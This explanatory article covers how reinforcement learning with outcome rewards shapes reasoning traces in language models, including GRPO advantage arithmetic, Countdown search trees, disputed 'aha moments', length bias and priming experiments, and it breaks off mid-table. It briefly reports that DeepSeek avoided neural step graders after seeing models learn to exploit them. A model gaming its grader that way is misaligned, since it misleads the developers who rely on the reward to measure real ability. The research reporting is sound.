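# Search-like reasoning in language models trained by reinforcement learning: backtracking, self-checking and subgoals in chains of thought

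## How reinforcement learning rewards a chain of thought

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To write, it draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous collection of documents. The model at this stage, before any reinforcement learning, is called a base model. Given a maths problem, it may continue with a correct solution, a wrong one or another problem, depending on what usually follows such text in its training documents.

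Reinforcement learning is a second stage of training, in which the model writes its own answers and becomes more likely to produce the high-scoring ones. Since late 2024, developers have used it to build reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Traces often read like a person's scratch paper, with an approach, then an objection to it, then a fresh start. Researchers disagree about whether the model is actually doing what such passages describe.

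The simplest form of the training does not reward these passages directly. A program compares the final answer with the known one and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, introduced the usual name for the method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a nearly pure case in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Its reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. The developers avoided using a neural network to grade the steps because they had seen models learn to exploit such graders. The prompt told the model to think before answering, but the training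 left open what the thinking should look like.

Much of the research on these traces uses Countdown, a game in which the player must reach a target number by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing a few given numbers. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. One solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) states the usual rule that the player must use each number exactly once. Under this rule, 25 + 3 + 4 is not a solution even though it equals 32, because it leaves out the 30. A short program can check all of this from the final expression alone, which makes the game convenient for RLVR.

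### One training step

Much of the open work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever picks the next action in a given situation. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) apply these terms to text in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. The situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's next-token probabilities.

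In each training step, the model first writes several complete answers to the same question, each with its own trace. The answers differ because the model samples tokens at random. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 16 samples for each of 32 questions, or 512 traces per step. The checking program then gives each sample a reward.

Next comes the advantage, a number that expresses how much better or worse a sample did than its siblings. For sample i with reward rᵢ,

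Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes eight answers to the 32 puzzle and two of them are right. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. The two positive advantages cancel the six negative ones. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that the advantages in a group always sum to zero.

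The method therefore scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same question. If one answer out of eight is right, it gets about +2.65. If seven are right, each gets only +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, therefore discards such questions and keeps sampling until the batch is full of questions with both right and wrong answers. The scale of the reward doesn't affect the advantages either. *DAPO* scores a wrong answer −1 instead of 0, and the example above still gives +1.73 and −0.58.

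The last part of the step changes the model. A positive advantage makes each token of the sample more likely in the context where it stood, and a negative advantage makes it less likely. Because training usually makes several adjustments from one batch of samples, GRPO borrows a brake from an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Write ρ for a token's new probability divided by the probability it had at sampling time. The quantity that training tries to increase is then, for each token,

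min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits, and ε is commonly 0.2. For a token in a winning sample, the expression stops growing once ρ passes 1.2. For a token in a losing sample, nothing more is to be had once ρ drops below 0.8. The limit does not forbid larger changes, as Shen and colleagues explain; it removes the incentive to make them.

Clipping holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, which matters for rare phrases. *DAPO* gives an example with ε at 0.2. A token with probability 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability, so clipping doesn't limit it. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Even if that token rose by the maximum in every round of sampling, it would need 22 rounds to pass one half. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 0.28 for this reason. The setting varies widely in practice.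 The first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, set ε to 10, which is hardly a limit. Clipping is also part of one explanation of why random rewards can improve certain models.

Many versions subtract a further penalty when the model drifts too far from a reference copy of itself. *DAPO* omits this penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to write long traces has to drift. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes training with the penalty as redistributing probability among outputs the base model could already write.

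Gandhi and colleagues trained their Countdown models with PPO instead of GRPO. PPO estimates advantages with a second network. They report anecdotally that performance was similar across algorithms. Their reward also depended almost entirely on whether the answer was correct, with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a bonus of 0.1 for correct format.

### The same credit for every token

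GRPO gives every token in a sample the same advantage. If a 3,000-token trace ends in a right answer, each token gets +1.73. Mishra and colleagues give a short proof. The only reward arrives at the end, so the total reward still to come is the same from every position. The group average that GRPO subtracts is also the same at every position. The difference therefore does not depend on a token's position, and a token in a decisive step gets the same advantage as a filler word.

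The phrase "wait, let me check" gets +1.73 in a winning sample, whether the check caught an error, confirmed a correct result or contributed nothing. In a losing sample it gets −0.58, even if the check was sound and the mistake came later. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise criticizes GRPO for raising or lowering the probability of useful derivations, repeated checks and abandoned branches together.

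Tokens that receive equal credit can still change by different amounts. *DRACO* (2026), a paper on training agents over long tasks, describes the advantage as a multiplier on each token's gradient, and a token that already has a probability of 0.99 has almost no room to rise. The original GRPO also gives less weight to each token in a longer trace, because it averages over the tokens of each sample before it averages over samples. *DAPO* changed this, partly because the model was learning too little from good long traces.

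Phrases that don't affect success won't necessarily accumulate. The model samples each token at random given the text before it, so such a phrase should appear at the same rate before right and wrong answers, and over enough samples the upward and downward pushes on its probability should cancel. In the group of eight, a phrase that occurs once in every sample gets a total push of 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding, ignoring differences in length and context.

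It is hard to get enough samples to isolate the effect of one phrase. Sixteen traces on the same question soon diverge, and after that each situation has only one continuation. The averaging has to happen across situations that are only loosely alike, so a phrase can be reinforced because of the contexts it appears in. If a model tends to write "let me check" when it is already on the right track, the phrase will appear more often in successful traces than in failed ones, and training may make it more likely even if the check did nothing.

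Zhou and colleagues offer some evidence that this happens. They replaced the flat credit with a weight for each step, based on which later steps depended on it, as marked by another language model, and whether it made the correct answer more probable. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, traces were 8 to 31% shorter than under plain GRPO across four benchmarks, and accuracy on a single attempt rose by 2.0 to 3.7 points. At that size, then, flat credit had been preserving text that wasn't needed to reach the answers, and the team's analysis suggests that some of this text was dead ends.

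### Countdown as a search tree

Whether a trace amounts to a search is easier to judge when all the options in a problem are known, as they are in Countdown. A position is the set of numbers still available. A move applies one operation to two of those numbers and replaces them with the result. The search tree contains every move from the opening position, then every move from each resulting position, until a single number remains on each branch.

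*LLM-First Search* (2025) counts the branches. With n numbers there are n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs and four operations for each pair, so four numbers allow 24 first moves. Three numbers then allow 12, and two allow 4. Multiplied out, this gives the 1,152 paths that Qin and colleagues report for a four-number game. The tree is shallow, only three moves deep, but wide. A small part of it looks like this:

```
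25, 30, 3, 4                              24 possible moves
├─ 25 + 4 = 29    leaves 29, 30, 3        12 possible moves
│   ├─ 29 + 3 = 32    leaves 32, 30        4 possible moves
│   │   ├─ 32 + 30 = 62                    miss
│   │   ├─ 32 − 30 = 2                     miss
│   │   ├─ 32 × 30 = 960                   miss
│   │   └─ 32 ÷ 30 = 1.07                  miss
│   └─ (11 other moves)
├─ 30 − 25 = 5    leaves 5, 3, 4          12 possible moves
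│   ├─ 5 + 3 = 8      leaves 8, 4          4 possible moves
│   │   ├─ 8 × 4 = 32                      target reached
│   │   └─ (3 other moves)
│   └─ (11 other moves)
└─ (22 other moves)
```

An ordinary program can search such a tree without insight. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) shows a run on a smaller puzzle, making 10 from 2, 3 and 5. The program first tries 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves 3 and 10, and from these it makes 13 and 7. It returns to the start and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leads to 11 and 1. It then returns again, tries 2 + 3 = 5, and finds 5 + 5 = 10. This is depth-first search, which follows one branch to the bottom, then goes back up to the last point with an untried option.

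Better programs choose which branch to visit first by using a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far each position is from the goal. One heuristic in *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) adds up the remaining numbers and compares the sum with the target. After 25 + 4 = 29, the numbers sum to 62, which is 30 away from the target of 32. After 30 − 25 = 5, they sum to 12, which is 20 away, so the program would visit that branch first, which is the right choice here. Heuristics also sometimes favor the wrong branch. Only about 57% of the 500,000 searches recorded for the paper reached the target.

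A reasoning model has no tree to walk through, only the text it has written so far. Here is an invented trace for the same puzzle, much shorter and tidier than real ones:

> I need 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. 25 + 4 = 29, and 29 + 3 = 32. Let me check that. The 30 is left over, and I have to use every number, so this won't work. I'll go back to the four numbers. If the last step is a multiplication by 4, the step before it has to give 8, because 8 × 4 = 32. So first I need to make 8 out of 25, 30 and 3. 30 − 25 = 5, and 5 + 3 = 8. Then 8 × 4 = 32. That uses each number once. The answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

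The trace contains the four behaviours that Gandhi and colleagues identified in the 2025 paper. *Verification*, or self-verification, is text in which the model checks its own result or step, as in the check that finds the 30 unused and the one at the end. *Backtracking* is abandoning the current approach and returning to an earlier point; here "Back to the four numbers" returns to the top of the tree. *Subgoal setting* is stating an intermediate target, here the 8. *Backward chaining* is reasoning from the desired result towards the starting numbers, here by working out what must come before a final multiplication by 4. In this trace the backward chaining produces the subgoal, but either can occur without the other. For example, "First I'll get rid of the 25" would set a subgoal without any reasoning back from 32.

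All four definitions describe text. To count the behaviours, the 2025 team had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each trace and report how many instances of each it contained. These counts show how often a trace backtracks, but not whether backtracking was a good idea. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) checks this in Countdown traces by flagging any backtrack that abandons a path which could have reached the target. The invented trace would pass, since no continuation of 25 + 4 = 29 gives 32. Backtracking from 30 − 25 = 5 would be flagged, because that path could still have led to 32.

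GRPO makes no such distinction. If this trace were one of the two rewarded samples in the group of eight, every token in it would get an advantage of +1.73, including those in the detour through 29. The few tokens of a rewarded sample that wrote (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 immediately and checked nothing would get the same advantage.

### Two readings of the same text

On one reading, a trace like this is a goal-directed search. The model generates options, evaluates them against a target, and uses the evaluations to decide what to do next. The remark about the unused 30 then actually tests the first attempt, and the model returns to the four numbers because the attempt failed that test. *DeepSeek-R1* describes its model in roughly these terms, as having learned to reflect and to explore alternative solutions systematically because doing so raised its score.

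On the other reading, the trace is a verbal habit. The model writes "let me check" and "this won't work" because earlier training copied or rewarded such text, and it may not be checking anything or rejecting an approach. The failed first attempt could also be part of this habit. Qin and colleagues suggest something similar for models trained to imitate written-out searches, in which the model reproduces the traces in its training data, including the mistake that comes before the correction.

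Both readings can be true of one model, for different phrases or different problems. Every word of the invented trace is consistent with either reading. They differ on what the model would have written next if the check had come out the other way, which experimenters can test by altering a step and letting the model continue.

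## When reflection and "aha moments" appear in training

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case of a model that reflected more and more in its chains of thought as reinforcement learning went on. DeepSeek trained it for 10,400 steps, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek gave no specific reward for checking work or trying a second approach, and did not prompt the model to do either.

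### What DeepSeek reported

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, while its traces grew steadily longer. The developers also counted how often the model used ten words that three experts had picked as signs of reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found a five- to sevenfold increase. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment".

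The phrase "aha moment" comes from the output of an intermediate version of R1-Zero, which was looking for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squared both sides, rearranged, squared again and reached a fourth-degree equation. Some lines later it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and proposed to re-evaluate the problem step by step. The algebra printed before this interruption is correct. The model then returned to the original equation and squared both sides, as it had at the start. DeepSeek printed the passage only up to about this point, so readers can't tell whether an insight followed.

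The word counts are hard to interpret because the answers also got longer. DeepSeek's list includes "but" and "however", which turn up in any long text. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave V3-Base and R1-Zero the same 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, and R1-Zero's answers were about eight times as long. If DeepSeek's figure is a raw count, the ten words may not have become more common per page. A change in the length limit may also explain when "wait" spiked. At step 8,200, around the time of the spikes, the developers doubled the maximum length of a trace to 65,536 tokens, and they credit this change with a jump in both length and accuracy.

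DeepSeek toned down its anthropomorphic descriptions after peer reviewers objected to some of the language, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. However, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature* in September 2025, still presents the aha passage as a sign of the model's "self-evolution". Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper, told Science News for *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that he doubts the tokens correspond to the steps of a solution. He also finds it strange to reward only the outcome and then conclude that the model has learned something about the process.

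The base model's pretraining data is another complication. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this data as ordinary web pages and e-books, but acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. The data ended in July 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so those answers were presumably ordinary chatbot replies and not long reasoning traces. Still, V3-Base had been trained on a great deal of worked mathematics and code, some of it machine-written, before reinforcement learning began.

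### Reflection before any reinforcement learning

Within days of R1-Zero's release, several groups reported aha moments in much smaller models. Liu, Chen and colleagues replied in a blog post that the behaviour was present at "epoch 0", before reinforcement learning began. They gave MATH problems to base models from several families and found self-reflection in all except the Llama 3 series. Gandhi and colleagues tested whether that difference matters by teaching a Llama model such behaviours before reinforcement learning.

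*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also tested V3-Base, the model DeepSeek had started from, and found reflection in its responses too. On a question about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and then gave the correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. On another problem, it rejected a solution and proposed looking for an error.

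Liu and colleagues counted reflection more strictly than DeepSeek did. They searched for 15 phrases such as "double-check" and "reconsider", and left out "wait" and "try again", which often appear without any reflection. Even the phrases they kept can produce false matches. For example, one answer used "check again" to describe a step in a loop that increases a number. They therefore also had GPT-4o-mini read the answers, and counted only the cases where both methods agreed.

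The most common phrases also differed by model family. Llama models often wrote "think again", while Qwen2.5 models tended to use phrases such as "double-check" and "re-evaluate". "Re-evaluate" never appeared in the DeepSeek models' answers. The team guesses that these differences come from the pretraining data. If so, at least the choice of words could be a verbal habit.

R1-Zero reflected more often than V3-Base, so training amplified a behavior the base model already had. It is less clear whether the extra reflection helped. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers with and without reflection. In nearly half the comparisons, the answers with reflection were no more accurate. Comparing finished answers can't rule out that reflection helped during training by leading the model to try more approaches, a possibility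 Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

### How dividing by length favours long wrong answers

Longer traces looked like a sign that the model was learning to deliberate. Liu and colleagues found a duller cause for part of the growth in GRPO's arithmetic. The original version divides each answer's advantage by its length. With the earlier advantages of +1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one, the push on each token is:

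| Length of the answer | Each token, if right | Each token, if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | +0.00346 | −0.00116 |
| 5,000 tokens | +0.000346 | −0.000116 |

The penalty for the whole answer is −0.58 at either length, but each token in the longer answer receives only a tenth as much of it. On a question the model usually fails, a phrase that leads to a quick wrong answer therefore loses probability faster than one that leads to another 4,500 tokens of wrong reasoning. Over many updates, wrong answers get longer even if the additional text never helps. Right answers are pushed toward being shorter, because short ones are reinforced more strongly per token.

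To remove this bias, the team dropped the division by length. They also dropped the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. They called the result Dr. GRPO and compared it with the original GRPO on the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Under both methods, answers grew longer as the reward rose, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this extra growth, and the model's wrong answers on the test benchmarks were much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. A Llama model with three billion parameters and extra pretraining in mathematics showed the same artefact. Under GRPO, its reward and answer length rose together, which could easily be mistaken for the emergence of long reasoning.

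The bias seems to affect length more than accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) examined training on only right or only wrong answers, then repeated the experiment with the corrected method and found the same accuracy trends.

It is unclear how much of R1-Zero's growth the length bias explains. Correct answers to the MATH questions averaged 621 characters for V3-Base and 4,965 for R1-Zero, although the bias should have made correct answers shorter. Some of the increase will come from harder problems that only R1-Zero could solve, but an eightfold rise suggests that longer reasoning also helped. R1-Zero's training may not even have had the bias, since the GRPO formula that Guo and colleagues print has no division by length. The bias probably did affect many of the smaller replications, because Liu and colleagues found the same division in the PPO code of five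 popular open-source training libraries.

### A search for aha moments in a million traces

The studies so far compared a base model with a finished one, or counted words. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) followed models through training and asked whether a change of approach led to better answers. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on three tasks: maths problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles around a grid to free one car. They also trained two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, on maths. Every 50 steps they saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and sampled eight answers per problem at each of four temperatures, which set how random the sampling is. This produced more than a million traces.

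They first looked for what they call reasoning shifts. A trace had to contain a cue such as "wait" or "actually", followed by a real change of plan, such as a new method or a rejected hypothesis. GPT-4o judged whether the plan had changed and was told to say no when in doubt. Its labels agreed well with the majority vote of human annotators, but this was checked on only 20 traces, and the annotators agreed much less well with each other.

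An aha moment had to meet three further conditions, for a given problem and checkpoint:

1. At every earlier checkpoint, the model almost always failed the problem.
2. At every earlier checkpoint, its answers to the problem rarely contained a shift.
3. At the current checkpoint, answers with a shift are more accurate than the model's answers overall, by more than a set margin.

The default threshold for each condition was one eighth. With eight answers per checkpoint, the first two conditions mean that no earlier answer was right and none contained a shift. Suppose that three of the eight current answers are right, and that only two answers, both right, contain a shift. Accuracy is 100% among answers with a shift and 37.5% overall, a gap of 62.5 points, well above the margin.

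Shifts appeared in 6.31% of all traces and did not become more common with training. Events that met all three conditions were rarer still, at 1.79% of samples for the 1.5B model. Traces with a shift were usually less accurate:

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
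| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, maths | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

For the 1.5B model, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro report an overall accuracy of 2.57% with a shift and 16.44% without. Much of that gap comes from one task, Rush Hour, which supplies about 70% of all the shifts and which the model almost never solved with or without one.

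The maths results are more informative, although hard problems probably cause both shifts and wrong answers. When the researchers compared answers to the same problem, the gap for Qwen2.5-7B shrank from 38 points to about 8. The gap was also about 8 points for the 1.5B model and about 5 for Llama. The apparent benefit on crosswords was no longer distinguishable from zero. The remaining gap in maths doesn't mean that shifts caused the wrong answers, since a model may be more likely to change course when its first attempt is already going badly.

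### Reconsidering on request

In another experiment, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro let the model answer, then prompted it to reconsider by querying it again with an added line: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones.

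The paper's introduction connects the 8.41-point gain with high uncertainty, but that figure covers all MATH-500 answers, including confident ones. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The second pass did help more where the first had high entropy, and this held for three wordings of the added line.

The benefit varied by task and model. Scores rose by 0.45 points on crosswords and hardly at all on Rush Hour. On maths, Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.97 points, while Llama 3.1-8B lost 4.19. A second pass also lets the model write more, so some of the gain may come from the additional text rather than the instruction to reconsider.

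These results are weak evidence about what large-scale training can produce. The models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, were already instruction-tuned, and improved only modestly. The 1.5B model went from 31% to 35% on maths in 950 steps, and Llama from 40% to 48% in 500. R1-Zero hardly used "wait" in its first 4,000 steps, so a run of 1,000 steps could easily end before anything similar began. The maths runs also capped answers at 750 tokens, which left little room for long reasoning.

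d'Aliberti and Ribeiro did test two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and again found few shifts and usually lower accuracy with them. The figures for R1 are shaky. Its shift rate on MATH-500 is at most 0.25% in the paper's main text and about 5% in its tables. R1 also solved only about 54% of the problems without a shift, whereas DeepSeek measured 97.3% on the same benchmark. Something in the set-up evidently kept R1 from working normally, and the maths prompt's limit of 750 tokens is a likely cause.

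### Aha moments in newer models

*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) later tested eleven much stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on 400 rebus puzzles. In a rebus, pictures, the arrangement of characters and similar-sounding words stand for a phrase. Rebuses are useful for studying aha moments because a solver often has to reinterpret a clue. In the paper's comparison, they produced 0.53 aha moments per problem, against 0.32 for AIME 2024 and 0.03 for MATH-500. The low rates that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found in maths may therefore be partly due to their choice of benchmark.

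The annotation method follows the content of a trace more closely than a search for the word "wait" does. After each step, it records the candidate answers, the clues used so far, and whether those clues support or contradict each candidate. It counts an aha moment only when there is an earlier position, an identifiable trigger, a revision of something central, and evidence for the revision.

For all eleven models, the last answer in the trace was right more often than the first. The gains ranged from 0.6 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 11.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 22.8% of its initially wrong answers and changed 5.9% of its initially right ones to wrong ones, raising its accuracy from 50.0% to 58.4%. Revision was associated with better answers on these puzzles, unlike in the small models' maths.

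The comparison covers only traces with a usable first and last answer, which can be unrepresentative of the full set. Doubao 2.1 Pro scored 86.4% on that subset and 41.2% on the full set. The visible traces averaged about 105 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 19,200 for Kimi K3, so for some closed models the visible text is unlikely to be the full reasoning.

In *AhaPro*, models often reached a better position, such as the right answer or a sounder reading of the clues, and then didn't keep it. GPT-5.5 dropped 7.7% of the better positions it reached, and Doubao dropped 60.2% (653 of 1,084). Even after explicitly detecting a conflict between their answer and the clues, models made no effective revision in 32.7% to 66.9% of traces, depending on the model. When the researchers removed the earlier reasoning and let the model continue from the conflict, it kept the wrong answer less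 often but found the right one only slightly more often.

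## How training selects among behaviours the base model already has

Many base models reflect before any reinforcement learning, and this affects what the training can do, because an outcome reward can strengthen only text that the model writes. If the model never tries an approach, that approach never gets a positive advantage. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model learns nothing from problems on which every sample fails, and that these are the hardest problems, where it most needs a new way of reasoning.

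A base model's coverage of a behaviour is the probability it already gives to that behaviour. Suppose training uses groups of 16 samples, as it did for R1-Zero. A solution that the model finds once in 100 attempts appears in about 15% of groups, while one that it finds once in 10,000 attempts appears in about 0.16%. Training strongly reinforces a solution that is the only success in its group, but only once the model has sampled it.

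*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) proposes a way around this using two copies of the model. One copy explores new strategies, which may make it worse for a while because most of them fail. The other learns from a filtered selection of the explorer's traces and then goes through ordinary RLVR, without ever being rewarded for novelty.

### Qwen and Llama under identical training

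Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown with the same settings (250 steps and four samples per puzzle). Both models started with low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

The team attributes the difference in results to the behaviours each model already had before training. Qwen verified its work, backtracked, set subgoals and reasoned backwards much more often than Llama did. Llama-3.1-70B showed more of these behaviours than the small Llama, but it still rarely backtracked, so a gap with Qwen remained. During training, Qwen verified and backtracked more as its performance improved, while Llama did little of either throughout.

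Two model families differ in many other ways, so the team also changed the behaviours directly. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve Countdown puzzles using only specified behaviours, and fine-tuned the models on 1,000 of these traces before reinforcement learning. They call this step priming. One dataset contained all four behaviours, one contained only backtracking, and three paired backtracking with one other behaviour. For Llama, the results were:

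| What Llama practised before reinforcement learning | Countdown result afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 30% |
| All four behaviours | as good as Qwen, or better |
| All four behaviours, in traces with wrong answers only | the same as with correct answers |
| An empty chain of thought | about 30–35% |
| Placeholder tokens, as many as in the four-behaviour traces | about 30–35% |

The placeholder result makes it unlikely that Llama's only limitation was the length of its output. Priming with empty chains of thought also harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviours it had started with.

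The most surprising result is that Llama evidently didn't need correct answers in its training examples. It may still have needed correct checks, because a Countdown trace can fail and still contain them. For example, a trace that never reaches 22 can include a correct remark that an attempt gives 1 and not 22. Every behavioural dataset also included backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether verification or subgoals would have been enough without it.

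After a model was primed with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more frequent, while subgoal setting and backward chaining faded. But subgoal setting and backward chaining each survived when the priming data paired them with backtracking alone. Whether training keeps a behaviour therefore seems to depend partly on which other behaviours the model has.

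Qwen also stopped stating its checks. Earlier in training it wrote remarks such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it listed attempts until it found the right one, without commenting on the failures. A count of verification phrases would show less checking, although the model still had to recognise the target when it reached it.

Priming with Countdown solutions might only teach a model to play Countdown, so the team tried a broader source. They classified documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and found that backtracking and verification were rare even there. They then built two datasets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the four behaviours and one with almost none, and continued Llama's pretraining on each. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on the rich dataset did about as well as Qwen, and the other improved only a little. However,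 a larger Qwen model had rewritten all the documents as questions, thoughts and answers, with instructions to include the behaviours in the rich set.

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on conversational behaviours, such as asking and answering one's own questions or raising an objection. The team trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown with a reward weighted 90% for accuracy and 10% for format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% in 250 steps, and self-questioning and conflicts between viewpoints became more common, although neither was directly rewarded. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160, then declined as fewer were needed. The team also primed models with either dialogues or monologues that solved the same problems correctly. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 38% accuracy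 with dialogues and 28% with monologues. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures at step 150 were 40% and 18%. Unprimed Qwen eventually caught up with its dialogue-primed version, so for that model the dialogues mainly sped up learning.

### Measuring coverage with a film quote

Clay and colleagues tested coverage on a task where they could measure it exactly. Each model earned a reward only if it produced the film quote about life being like a box of chocolates. They first measured how often each model already produced the quote. They then fine-tuned one version of each model to produce it more often and another to suppress it.

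| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned on the quote | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, fine-tuned on the quote | 7.96% | 92.5% |

Qwen2-7B made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned the quote almost perfectly. The paper describes Qwen3-1.7B as having failed, though its rate of producing the quote rose about twentyfold. Both small models succeeded once fine-tuning had raised their starting rates, so their size was not what held them back. Every version in which fine-tuning had suppressed the quote started at 0% and stayed there.

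The researchers then replaced the all-or-nothing reward with a dense one, which gave partial credit based on how many single-character changes were needed to turn the output into the quote. Qwen3-1.7B now reached 48.8%, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0%. Models that started at 0% still never produced the quote.

The team repeated the test on a 2025 AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the right answer, 117, in 3.9% of samples before training. An all-or-nothing reward raised this only to 10.2%, although a similar starting rate had been enough for the film quote. No single threshold therefore applies to every task. A dense reward, for which another language model graded each trace for five steps of the solution, raised the rate to 92.2%. The model learned to combine partial steps into solutions that differed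 from the one the researchers had used for fine-tuning.

A version that fine-tuning had suppressed to 0% never reached 117, even with the dense reward. Its average reward still rose to about 0.6, the score for answering 118, which a solver gets by counting the pair (0, 0) twice.

In Clay and colleagues' experiments, partial credit greatly helped some models that already succeeded occasionally, but no model starting from 0% learned to reach the full target. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that a good enough dense reward can teach behaviours the base model almost never produces. For the AIME problem, someone also had to know the solution in advance to decide which steps deserved credit.

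### Does training add ability or sharpen it?

Many researchers describe RLVR as sharpening, meaning that it makes the base model's existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. The best-known evidence comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models by pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k sampled answers. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

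Take a test with two problems. The base model solves the easier one 30% of the time and the harder one 1% of the time. After training, it solves the easier one 90% of the time, but the harder one only 0.01% of the time. The average scores are then:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
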